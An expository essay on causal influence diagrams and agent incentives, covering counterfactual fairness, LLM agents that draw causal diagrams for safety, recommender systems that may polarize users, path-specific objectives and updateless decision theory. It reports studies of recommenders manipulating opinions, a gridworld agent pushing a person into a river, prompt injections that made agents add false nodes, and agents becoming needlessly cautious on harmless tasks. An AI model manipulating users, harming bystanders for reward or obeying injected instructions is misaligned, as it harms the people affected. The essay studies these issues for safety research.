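Kusner and colleagues found a weak effect of this kind in data on 21,790 American law students. They drew arrows from both race and sex to the students' earlier grades, admission test scores and first-year law school grades, so the diagram alone does not distinguish the effects of race from those of sex. After fitting the model, they changed the students' race or sex in it and compared the predictions of ordinary predictors. The predictions shifted when race changed, but hardly at all when sex changed, because the estimated effect of sex on earlier grades and test scores was small.

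### Two graphs that fit the same records

Now suppose that race doesn't affect which school a student attends. The two are correlated only because both depend on the neighborhood where the student was born. The modeler removes race → high school from the original graph and adds:

- neighborhood → race
- neighborhood → high school

The graph no longer has a directed path from race to the predicted grade, so it no longer admits a response incentive on race. It admits one on neighborhood instead.

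The university's records could be identical in both cases. For example, a city might have two equally large racial groups of students, A and B, with 80% of group A and 40% of group B attending a well-funded school. In the first case, race affects schooling directly and produces these rates. In the second, half of all students are born in the north of the city, where 75% belong to group A and everyone attends a well-funded school. The rest are born in the south, where 25% belong to group A and 20% of each group attends a well-funded school. This also gives 80% for group A and 40% for group B.

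If the program predicts a grade of 3.5 for students from well-funded schools and 3.0 for everyone else, its predictions average 3.4 for group A and 3.2 for group B in both worlds. But in the first world, intervening to set every student's race to A would give an average prediction of 3.4, and setting it to B would give 3.2. In the second world, the average would be 3.3 either way. The program is therefore counterfactually unfair in the first world and fair in the second.

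Recording the neighborhood might not settle which graph is right. Race may affect where a family can live, which then affects the school. In that case the graph is the chain race → neighborhood → high school, and the response incentive on race returns. The chain and the common cause both imply that race and school are unrelated within each neighborhood, so no amount of passively collected data can distinguish the two graphs. Such graphs are called observationally equivalent.

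Epidemiologists have the same problem with socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* cites an argument by Kaufman and Cooper that a person's social position is downstream of race in a racially stratified society. But it notes that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, because of earlier social and historical processes. The right drawing may therefore depend on when researchers measured socioeconomic position.

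Value of information is less sensitive to this choice, because it depends on probabilities and not on the direction of causation. Race has no value of information in any of these graphs, since the program already sees the high school. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who treats an attribute as protected should typically protect its causes too, such as the race of a student's mother. This rule makes fairness judgments less sensitive to the modeling choice, because the neighborhood in the common-cause graph also becomes a protected attribute, and the response incentive on it is a warning sign, as the one on race was.

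### Whether race can be a cause

The definition of a response incentive assumes that it makes sense to set a student's race and let the consequences follow. Some statisticians deny this. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, agree with Paul Holland's 1986 maxim, "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a person a race or gender, so they find it ambiguous to ask how someone would have done with a different one. They prefer to ask about components that someone could change. For example, about 27% more men than women correctly answered a question about basketball on an SAT math exam in the 1980s. Suk and Lyu would ask how a woman would have done with the exposure to sports typical of men.

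*On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) also avoids intervening on race itself. It describes conditions under which an estimated "effect of race" can be interpreted as the inequality that would remain if racial groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status early in life.

Judea Pearl and James Woodward allow interventions that no human could carry out. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can adjust it. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even though nobody could carry them all out together. Researchers who randomize the names on job applications are intervening on one aspect of race, employers' perception of it.

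The dispute has become personal at times. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) quotes a remark that many of the skeptical statisticians have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race and sex affect SAT scores. That may be a reason to examine their argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

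Another objection is that race may not be a single thing. Sen and Wasow describe it as a "bundle of sticks", and *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) points out that this makes it unclear how to interpret any counterfactual about race. If going to a certain kind of school is one of the sticks, race and high school are not logically independent, so a causal model shouldn't have a separate node for each.

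A single node for "race" combines components that can have different incentives, so a modeler can avoid much of this dispute by replacing it with the component that matters to the university. If the node is family wealth at birth and wealth affects schooling, the graph admits a response incentive on it. If the node is the race a reader would infer from the student's name, and that inference doesn't affect which school the student attends, the graph admits no response incentive on it, because the program doesn't receive the name as input.

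### What an extra arrow can change

Adding an arrow can create a directed path but can't remove one, so a graph that admits an instrumental control incentive will still admit it however many arrows the modeler adds. In the original grade graph, the program has no such incentive on grades because its predictions don't affect them. If lecturers see the predictions and mark differently as a result, the modeler has to add an arrow from predicted grade to grade. The program might then become more accurate by making self-fulfilling predictions, and the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the grade.

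Adding an information link can remove the other three incentives. If Mr Jones can see the actual weather as well as the forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn, the forecast is useless to him, and the graph no longer admits any of those incentives on the forecast.

Adding or removing an information link can also remove one incentive and create another. Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the grade predictor, which eliminates the response incentive on race. But race then gains value of information, because it is a clue to the hidden school. If the program gained access to race, or to something correlated with race, it would have a reason to use that information. Restoring the link from high school reverses both results.

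| Graph | Response incentive on race | Response incentive on gender | Value of information for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | no | no |
| With gender → grade | yes | yes | no |
| With neighborhood as a common cause | no | no | no |
| Original, with the high school hidden | no | no | yes |

Arrows between chance nodes don't block any paths, so they can't make an observation useless in this way. A modeler who finds that a variable has no value of information should therefore check whether any ordinary arrows are missing and whether the agent really makes the other observations in the diagram.

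Adding an arrow can remove an actual incentive even though the graph still admits it. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer sees only the car, its predictions respond to race.

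Suppose, to simplify, that a car's redness is the sum of a number for race and a number for aggressiveness. An insurer that sees both the car and the driver's race can subtract the number for race and recover the one for aggressiveness. Its predictions then depend only on aggressiveness, and they would be the same if the driver's race were different. Giving the insurer access to race removes the response incentive on race, but the graph can't show this because it doesn't include the formula.

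### Where the arrows come from

Four of the seven arrows in the grade graph (the two information links and the two arrows into accuracy) follow from the system's design. The other three are claims about schools and students, as is the absence of an arrow from gender to grade.

Experiments can show that an arrow belongs in the graph, but they are worse at showing that it doesn't. If a university moved randomly chosen students to a different school and their average grade stayed the same, the move might still have helped half of them as much as it harmed the other half. Kusner and colleagues raise this problem for fairness tests that compare only averages. They add that infinitely many sets of structural functions fit the same experimental data, so claims about what would have happened to a particular person are partly conjecture. On these grounds, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction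 to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish questions about seeing, doing and imagining. Response incentives belong to the third kind, because they depend on a comparison between what the agent did and what it would have done.

Without experiments, modelers can use causal discovery algorithms, which look for graphs that fit the statistical patterns in a dataset. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three common algorithms to the same census-based income data. PC drew an arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES found a directed path from sex to salary but none from race. FCI allows for hidden common causes and leaves an arrow's direction open when the data don't determine it. Of the four attributes the researchers examined for fairness, only marital status had a fully directed path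 to salary in FCI's graph.

An analyst who had run only GES might have reported that race doesn't affect salary. Zanna and colleagues insist that the algorithm supports only the weaker statement that it found no path from race to salary with these variables and assumptions. The data also lacked many plausible mechanisms, including discrimination and inherited wealth. The researchers propose attaching a "Causal Card" to each fairness claim to record its assumptions, its known omissions and whether it holds up in other plausible models.

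### Diagrams drawn by language models

Language models can also draw the arrows. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has language-model agents draw CIDs to guide their own actions. Given the task and a list of possible actions, the model builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. It labels each utility node as either helpfulness or safety. Software checks the diagram for structural errors such as loops. The agent then gets the diagram as text, with instructions to locate its current stage and consider the consequences before acting. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

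Hahm and colleagues tested this on three sets of tasks, using language models from 2024. On phone-control tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 80% of the risky requests, 54 percentage points more than with an existing safety prompt. In one task, a user asked the agent to share their latest message, which contained a verification code. The diagram had a utility node for privacy violations, and the agent asked for consent first. With the existing safety prompt, the agent said it shouldn't share sensitive information and then shared it.

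On 4,050 tests with harmful code, the GPT-4o agent refused 47% of the time, compared with 31% for an existing safety prompt and 18% for a basic one. The improvement was smaller on a third set of tasks, many of which were so openly harmful that agents already refused them. Each action cost about three times as much as before. The agents also became more cautious on some harmless phone tasks, for example by asking permission to read a text message the user had told them to search.

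Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared only during the task. Without revisions, the phone agent's refusal rate fell from 80% to 37%, while the refusal rate on the code tests, where the danger was visible from the start, barely changed. But revision also exposes the diagram to attack. When a message on the phone contained malicious instructions, agents based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams. The Gemini agent avoided only 1 of 10 such attacks and the Qwen agent only 3, whereas the agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided all 10.

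These results show that drawing a diagram can make an agent behave more safely, but they don't show that the diagram's arrows are correct. The software check doesn't distinguish false arrows from true ones. The main comparisons also don't include an agent that gets the same nodes with the wrong arrows, so the benefit may come largely from having a list of possible harms. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) studies planning in artificial worlds with known causal graphs. This setting is better suited to testing the arrows because the experimenter can look up the true consequence of every action. The paper also notes that current language models do poorly on formal questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

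In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that an arrow proposed by a language model is not causal evidence. The model may have drawn it because of the data, a common belief in its training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism, and once the arrow is in the graph, it is hard to tell which. The same problem arises less obviously when an agent drops a variable without saying so, or gives an ambiguous arrow a direction to make the graph easier to read. They would let agents prepare data, explain methods and suggest assumptions, but would allow a suggestion into the analysis only if a user or expert explicitly adopts it.

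This rule is sensible for incentive diagrams too, although human modelers also draw many of their arrows from general knowledge. An expert's arrow isn't evidence in itself, but a reviewer can ask the expert for reasons and check them. In a machine-drawn diagram, the omissions need the most attention. A reviewer can question an arrow from gender to grade if it is there, but may never notice if it is missing unless the model that drew the diagram has to list the pairs it left unconnected and give a reason for each.

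## Dependencies that the arrows do not show

An influence diagram may not determine whether a system will try to change its users, even if every variable, label and arrow is right. The best-known case is a content recommender in *Agent Incentives*, where Everitt and colleagues proposed a redesign meant to make it safe. Kenton and colleagues later found that engineers could build the redesigned system in two ways that share a diagram but lead to opposite behavior. Everitt is an author of both papers, so he was partly correcting his own work.

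### From actual clicks to predicted clicks

The original recommender chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. It sees a model of the user's opinions, not the opinions themselves:

- original opinion → user model
- user model ⇢ post
- original opinion → influenced opinion
- post → influenced opinion
- influenced opinion → clicks
- post → clicks

The graph contains the path post → influenced opinion → clicks, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion. People with extreme views may click more predictably, in which case the recommender could get more clicks by pushing users toward such views.

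In the redesign, the utility is the number of clicks that a predictor expects, given the post and the model of the user's original opinion. Two new arrows replace the two arrows into clicks:

- user model → predicted clicks
- post → predicted clicks

Posts still change opinions, but no arrow leaves the influenced opinion, so the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on it. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the redesigned system has no incentive to manipulate opinions. They added that the predictor must describe the original user and must not incorporate changes of opinion. Their conclusion depends on this condition, which the diagram does not show.

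### Two recommenders with the same diagram

Some made-up numbers illustrate the problem. A moderate user sees either a neutral post or a polarizing one. The neutral post does not change the user's opinion and gets a click with probability 0.5. The polarizing post makes the user extreme with probability *q* = 0.5, before the user decides whether to click. Users who stay moderate click on it with probability 0.4, and users who become extreme click with probability 0.8.

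A system that maximizes actual clicks shows the polarizing post, because that post gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 clicks on average.

The result of the redesign depends on how engineers build the predictor. Suppose it estimates how likely a moderate user is to click if their opinion stays the same. It gives the polarizing post 0.4, so the system shows the neutral one. But engineers might instead fit the predictor to past logs, which record each user's opinion before seeing a post and whether they clicked. In those logs, 60% of moderate users who saw the polarizing post clicked on it, some of them because the post had changed their opinion. The predictor then gives the post 0.6, so the system shows it and polarizes users again.

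| The system maximizes | Neutral post | Polarizing post | Choice at *q* = 0.5 | Choice at *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.4*q* | polarizing | neutral |
| Predicted clicks of an unchanged user | 0.5 | 0.4 | neutral | neutral |
| Predicted clicks, from a predictor fitted to logs | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.4*q* | polarizing | neutral |

The first and last systems switch to the polarizing post when *q* rises above 0.25. The last two have the same diagram.

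Engineers who want the safe predictor can't get it from click logs alone. A post that changed nobody's opinion but appealed to 60% of moderate users would leave the same records. To tell the two cases apart, the engineers would need other data, such as a survey of users' opinions after they see the post. Even then, the users who stayed moderate might differ in other ways from those who did not.

### Arrows between mechanisms

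Kenton and colleagues found the difference by drawing a mechanized causal graph, which adds a node for the rule behind each variable. Three of these rules matter here. The rule behind the influenced opinion is how users react to posts, which includes *q*. The rule behind predicted clicks is the predictor, and the rule behind the post is the system's policy. The ordinary arrows are the same for both recommenders, but the arrows between mechanisms differ:

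- **Predictor of an unchanged user:** predictor → policy
- **Predictor fitted to logs:** users' reactions → predictor → policy

An experimenter could detect the extra arrow by lowering *q* from 0.5 to 0.1 in every round, including the rounds that supply the logs. A predictor fitted to the new logs would give the polarizing post 0.44, and the system would switch to the neutral post. A predictor of an unchanged user would still give 0.4, so a system using it would not switch. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret the switch as goal-directed influence on users, since the system adapts to how its posts change them.

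The procedure for discovering agents doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it returns the same influence diagram for both systems. It labels decisions and utilities using only terminal arrows, and the arrow from users' reactions to the predictor is not terminal because the predictor doesn't adapt in order to bring anything about. The resulting diagram is correct, but converting the mechanized graph into it discards the arrow that distinguishes the two systems.

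Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analyst can trust graphical incentive analysis only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. A decision rule may depend on other mechanisms, but the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes must not. The same condition appears in their theorem on when an analyst can convert a mechanized graph into an influence diagram and back without losing anything.

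They consider the condition reasonable in many cases, because researchers often assume that causal mechanisms are independent. For example, the same physical law relates altitude to temperature in every country, even though the countries' altitudes differ. But the condition is much less plausible for a component trained on human behavior. A click predictor fitted to users' reactions violates it, and so does a reward model fitted to people's ratings if the system's outputs can change how people rate.

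It can also fail for MONA, the myopic training method of Farquhar and colleagues, if the overseer learned what to approve of by watching which actions led to high rewards. The approval rule then depends on how later states produce reward, and the diagram doesn't show this dependence.

Roman Leventov, commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, argued that the original diagram mixes two levels by placing the user model among the ordinary variables. He considered the user model a mechanism because it represents how the user's preferences work. In his version, the user model and the click predictor learn together from data and influence each other. But he agreed that if the predictor is a fixed formula, the arrows into it disappear, and a change in users' reactions need not affect it.

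### Whether the diagram was wrong

The theorem behind the path criterion still holds in this example. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion only if changing this user's opinion would change the system's utility. Under the redesign it wouldn't, even if engineers fitted the predictor to logs. If this user were immune to polarization, the system would still show the polarizing post and receive a predicted score of 0.6. It chooses the post because similar posts polarized earlier users and got their clicks.

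*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Under the paper's definition of intention, the log-fitted recommender therefore cannot intentionally polarize its users, even though they see the same posts as they would from a system that maximizes clicks.

A more detailed ordinary diagram can reveal the problem through a different incentive. Suppose the modeler adds a node for users' susceptibility to polarizing posts (*q*) and another for the predictor, which the system can consult before choosing a post:

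- susceptibility → influenced opinion
- susceptibility → predictor
- predictor → predicted clicks
- predictor ⇢ post

The graph still rules out an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion, but it now admits a response incentive on susceptibility, through the path susceptibility → predictor ⇢ post. If the predictor instead models an unchanged user, there is no arrow from susceptibility to the predictor, and so no response incentive. An analyst who checks only control incentives would miss this difference.

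Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also find that it can be ambiguous which nodes and arrows describe a training setup. They warn against looking only at the objective. For example, a language model can learn to manipulate people by imitating manipulative text from the internet, even if manipulation would not help it achieve the objective its designers intended. Yet *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) summarizes the 2021 analysis as showing what an agent is incentivized to do, given a causal graph. For the two recommenders, the analyst also needs to know how the engineers obtained the predictor.

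### Later work on dependent mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues suggested extending incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms but left this to future work. *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, the main formal treatment since then, lets an agent's decision rule depend on any other mechanism and gives a graphical test for which ones matter. If every agent plays a best response, for instance, the test identifies exactly those mechanisms that could change an agent's best decision rule. But the paper treats the rules behind chance and utility variables as fixed parameters, so arrows between mechanisms can lead only into decision rules. The formalism therefore cannot represent the arrow from users' reactions to the predictor, which leads into the rule behind a utility node.

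*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* also uses arrows from other mechanisms into decision rules. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) instead use mechanism nodes to distinguish theories of how an agent's own choice should affect its beliefs about what will happen. None of this work gives an incentive criterion for the log-fitted recommender. Until one exists, a modeler can ask what data shaped each learned component, and whether those data would have been different if the agent's outputs had affected people differently.

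### Scoring actions as if opinions had not changed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains how to build a recommender with the safe kind of predictor. It starts from delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. One example is a person's political beliefs, which it may be unethical to rank. Another is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to manipulate. Designers often know what they want from the rest of the environment, such as how much bandwidth a recommender should use.

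A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and scores each possible action *a* by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

where *Z* is the delicate state and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value it would have had under the default. This is a nested counterfactual, as in the definition of an instrumental control incentive.

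In the recommender example, let the default be the neutral post. Showing the polarizing post instead raises the expected number of clicks from 0.5 to 0.6. If the user's opinion stayed moderate, showing the polarizing post would lower the number from 0.5 to 0.4. The change of opinion therefore accounts for a gain of 0.2. A path-specific objective excludes that gain, so the system shows the neutral post.

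When an agent makes several decisions, the method assumes that the agent will make later ones using the policy it currently expects to follow, so each decision can be analyzed separately. Farquhar and colleagues then remove every arrow through which that decision could directly or indirectly affect the delicate state. No directed path then leads from the decision to the delicate state, so by the path criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that state.

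Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of approach as hiding an incentive instead of removing it. The real environment still rewards polarization with clicks, but the system optimizes using a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its posts don't change opinions. The incentive can therefore return through any other process that depends on real clicks. If a company trains several recommenders this way and keeps the one that gets the most real clicks, it selects for polarization.

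### Choosing what would have happened anyway

The designer has to estimate what the delicate state would have been without the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate how the state would develop under a policy the designer trusts.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how the state tends to develop by itself.
- **Fixed state:** assume that it keeps its current value.

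The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If it follows the environment's real response to the action, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The log-fitted predictor fails this condition because its estimate for each post includes the opinions that the post produced. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the redesign in *Agent Incentives* as using a fixed state, where engineers learn a model of the user's preferences and then freeze it.

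The choice of baseline can change which post the system shows. Suppose extreme users click on neutral posts with probability 0.3, and the baseline policy picks one of the two posts at random. Under that policy, a quarter of users become extreme. The neutral post then scores 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.45, while the polarizing post scores 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The system shows the polarizing post, although it has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. With a fixed state, it would show the neutral post.

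This case also shows that a path between mechanisms doesn't prove manipulation. If *q* fell below one third, the system with the random baseline would switch to the neutral post, so its policy responds to how users react. But it adapts to the opinions users are predicted to have under the baseline, and its score does not reward changing users' opinions. A test for adaptation alone would not distinguish this system from one that is rewarded for the influence of its own posts.

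A path-specific effect is harder to estimate than an ordinary one, and experiments can't generally measure it over more than one step. A post might affect which users return tomorrow, and the mix of users might affect clicks both directly and through later opinions. The objective combines the direct effect of the post that the system actually showed with the opinions that would have followed from the default, and no single experiment can produce both. Designers can calculate the effect in a simulator, or estimate it with further assumptions that may be wrong. They also need to know the causal graph, even though this method is meant to repair an ambiguous diagram, and to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult for beliefs.

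### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small artificial world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10. The method treats the person's position as the delicate state. The agent then scores its actions as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long way.

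The agent still responds to where the person really is, so if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When 10% of its moves were random, it sometimes barged the person by accident and then took the open path. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. Under a reward that subtracts 11 for barging, it earned 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it earned without random moves.

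The other experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. The experimenters treated users' interests as delicate but considered it acceptable to influence users' loyalty, since a site may build loyalty by giving good service. Population-based training uses a score to choose which recommenders to copy. To apply the path-specific objective, the experimenters changed this score so that it no longer rewarded recommenders for changing users' interests.

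Over 100 runs, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the experimenters intended. The calculations added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues proposed, reduced drift early on by slowing learning, but later made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

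Users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics. The experiment supports the claim that the method weakens the pressure to change users, but it also shows that users can change a great deal without that pressure.

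### Side effects and welcome influence

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if actions that don't aim to change it are unlikely to harm it. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable. Suppose moderate users in the earlier example click on the polarizing post with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. Under a path-specific objective that holds their opinions fixed, the polarizing post then scores 0.55 and the neutral post 0.5. The system therefore shows the polarizing post and makes half its users extreme as a side effect.

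The paper argues that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people already encounter influences in many directions. It also acknowledges that stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove, and that it fails if the content people find most interesting also radicalizes them. That possibility is the main concern about recommenders, so designers can't assume stability in the case where they most need it.

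Some broader definitions include side effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentives to influence a person's reward function broadly enough to include influence that the instrumental control definition would treat as accidental. A later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds an "impact incentive" for variables that an agent will affect, whether intentionally or not. These definitions are better for finding out whether users will change, while the narrower one is better for finding out whether the system benefits when they do.

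Some influence is also welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to stopping recommenders from ever changing users' preferences, because users often consent to such changes. Someone who wants to learn to enjoy classical music may want a recommender to change their taste. The paper proposes that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what they come to prefer. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a news recommender should change its readers' beliefs to keep them informed. A single node for "opinion" combines these changes with radicalization, so a path-specific objective that treats the whole node as delicate gives the system no credit for any of them.

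## Writing the scenario as a world program

Decision theorists have long argued about what an agent should do when someone has predicted its action. As with the two recommenders, the answer depends on what determines the prediction. Some decision theorists write such cases as a world program, code that calls the agent's decision procedure and returns an outcome or payoff. The programmer must state exactly where the code calls that procedure, and this choice can reverse what the agent should do.

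### The agent as a subroutine

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, introduced world programs as part of what became updateless decision theory. The agent is a procedure *S* that takes its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The physical world is a program that runs *S*. To choose, the agent works out how the program would run if *S* returned each possible output, then returns the output whose result it likes best.

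The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't discard possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In Dai's example, Counterfactual Mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100 it has. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends up with $100 either way. An updateless agent therefore pays even when it can see that the coin landed heads.

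Dai's original agent picks an output for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an agent that first finds the best complete policy *f*, by maximizing

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight the agent gives to the course of events *E* if it adopts *f*. Only then does it look up what *f* prescribes for the input it has received.

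### Two programs for the transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a version with two transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the large box on seeing it full, and is otherwise empty. The agent sees the contents and then takes either the large box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). An updateless theorist could write the problem like this, assuming a perfect predictor:

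```
def world(S):
    if S("full") == "one box":     # prediction
        large = 1000000
        choice = S("full")         # choice
    else:
        large = 0
        choice = S("empty")
    if choice == "both boxes":
        return large + 1000
    return large
```

An agent that one-boxes when the large box is full gets $1,000,000, while an agent that would two-box finds the large box empty and gets $1,000 from the small one. The best policy is to one-box, even though the agent can see another $1,000.

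Now suppose the predictor consults a separate copy of the agent whose answer is a constant in the program. Only one line changes:

```
    if old_copy("full") == "one box":
```

If the copy one-boxes, the large box is full whatever *S* returns, so two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If the copy two-boxes, the large box is empty, so the agent's response to a full box doesn't affect the payoff. The table assumes that an agent facing an empty large box takes both boxes.

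| Response to a full box | Prediction calls *S* | Separate copy one-boxes | Separate copy two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The programs differ only in the outcome they would produce if the agent's response did not match its copy's.

### Whether the program assumes its answer

Gary Drescher, who had written about such problems in a 2006 book, raised the separate-copy program with Dai in an online discussion. He agreed that Dai's program was correct but asked what principle justified choosing it. Both programs describe the same physical events: the predictor examines the agent and fills the box, and then the agent chooses. A causal decision theorist holds that a different choice would not change the earlier prediction. A programmer who calls *S* in both places has rejected that view before calculating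 anything.

Drescher had the same worry about the agent's inputs. If the programmer writes the full box into the program as a fixed fact, no predictor remains and two-boxing wins by $1,000. If *S* instead receives the full box as input, the program also covers the case where the box is empty, and one-boxing can win.

The discussion began with a harder case that shows why Dai wanted the program to determine what depends on what. The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of two things is true: the agent would one-box on seeing it full, or a certain digit of pi is 0. The agent also values the digit being 0 as much as a billion dollars. An agent that sees the full box and treats its contents as fixed might conclude that two-boxing would make the digit 0. Dai's program computes the digit without calling *S*, so the agent's choice can't affect it. If the digit has a 10% chance of being 0,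 one-boxing earns an average of $900,100 from the boxes, while two-boxing earns $101,000.

Dai replied to Drescher that *S* is a constant, the code of updateless decision theory itself, rather than a variable the programmer happens to use twice. A real agent would also not be given a world program. It would consider all possible world programs and work out which ones call it with its current memories and observations. In a thought experiment, we assume that the predictor has already given the agent good reason to believe its account of the setup, and that account is part of the agent's input.

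This explains how an agent could learn that it is in Newcomb's problem, but not when code that never mentions *S* still depends on *S*. Dai's original post counts a subroutine as dependent on *S* if it always returns the same output as *S*, or just the first bit of that output. The agent detects such links with a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but Dai left open how it would work. If this subroutine found that `old_copy` must match *S*, the agent would one-box in Drescher's program too. Drescher's question would then apply to the subroutine instead of the program.

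Another participant said that the world program is part of the problem statement, not its analysis. If two translations of the same story return different payoffs for any possible *S*, the story is underspecified. On this view, Drescher's program describes a predictor who studied somebody else. If the program also requires *S* to match `old_copy`, it already contains the agent's answer, so the agent has nothing to choose.

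Drescher answered that the story specifies every physical fact, including what the agent receives for the choice it actually makes. It omits only what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and he thought the main job of a decision theory was to supply that. He concluded that the solution, not the problem, was underspecified. This seems right if the aim is to decide between causal and updateless decision theory. A programmer may stipulate that the prediction varies with the choice, but then the two theories no longer disagree about Newcomb's problem, because the stipulation settles the point they dispute.

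Drescher made a similar objection about "agent simulates predictor", one of the open problems that cousin_it (2010) listed in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*. In this problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction by simulation. Vladimir Nesov argued that the predictor might as well be a rock, since its output doesn't depend on the agent. Drescher replied that this was true only in updateless theory's own sense of "depend", and that the theory alone couldn't justify that sense. When Dai returned to the thread 13 years later, he rejected the comparison with a rock because the predictor can reason that the agent will simulate it, treat the prediction as settled and take both boxes. The predictor therefore predicts two-boxing, and the powerful agent gets only $1,000. Dai still considered the problem unsolved.

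### When two computations count as the same

Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, tells an agent to choose the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome. It relies on subjunctive dependence, a term Levinstein and Soares use in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Physical systems that implement the same mathematical function would all give the same result for logical reasons, even though none causes the others to do so.

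William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that there is no fact about whether two systems implement the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative", as ours does. A predictor's simulation also needs interpreting, so functional decision theory could recommend either choice, depending on an arbitrary reading of the symbols. On a permissive reading, part of the US economy might also happen to implement the agent's algorithm, and the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

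One reply is that the calculators don't need to be the same. If ours displayed a different sum, the foreign one would display the negative of that sum, and Dai's approach requires only this connection. MacAskill anticipated this reply, and he thinks any account of when one process depends on another in this way will have the same trouble with interpretation.

In a comment on MacAskill's post, the decision theorist Abram Demski argued that the indeterminacy affects other theories too. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for, has trouble when the agent is a program that can prove facts about its own actions. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein find a similar gap in causal decision theory. The theory needs a graph in which one node represents the agent's action, and nobody has a general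 method for finding that node among transistors or neurons.

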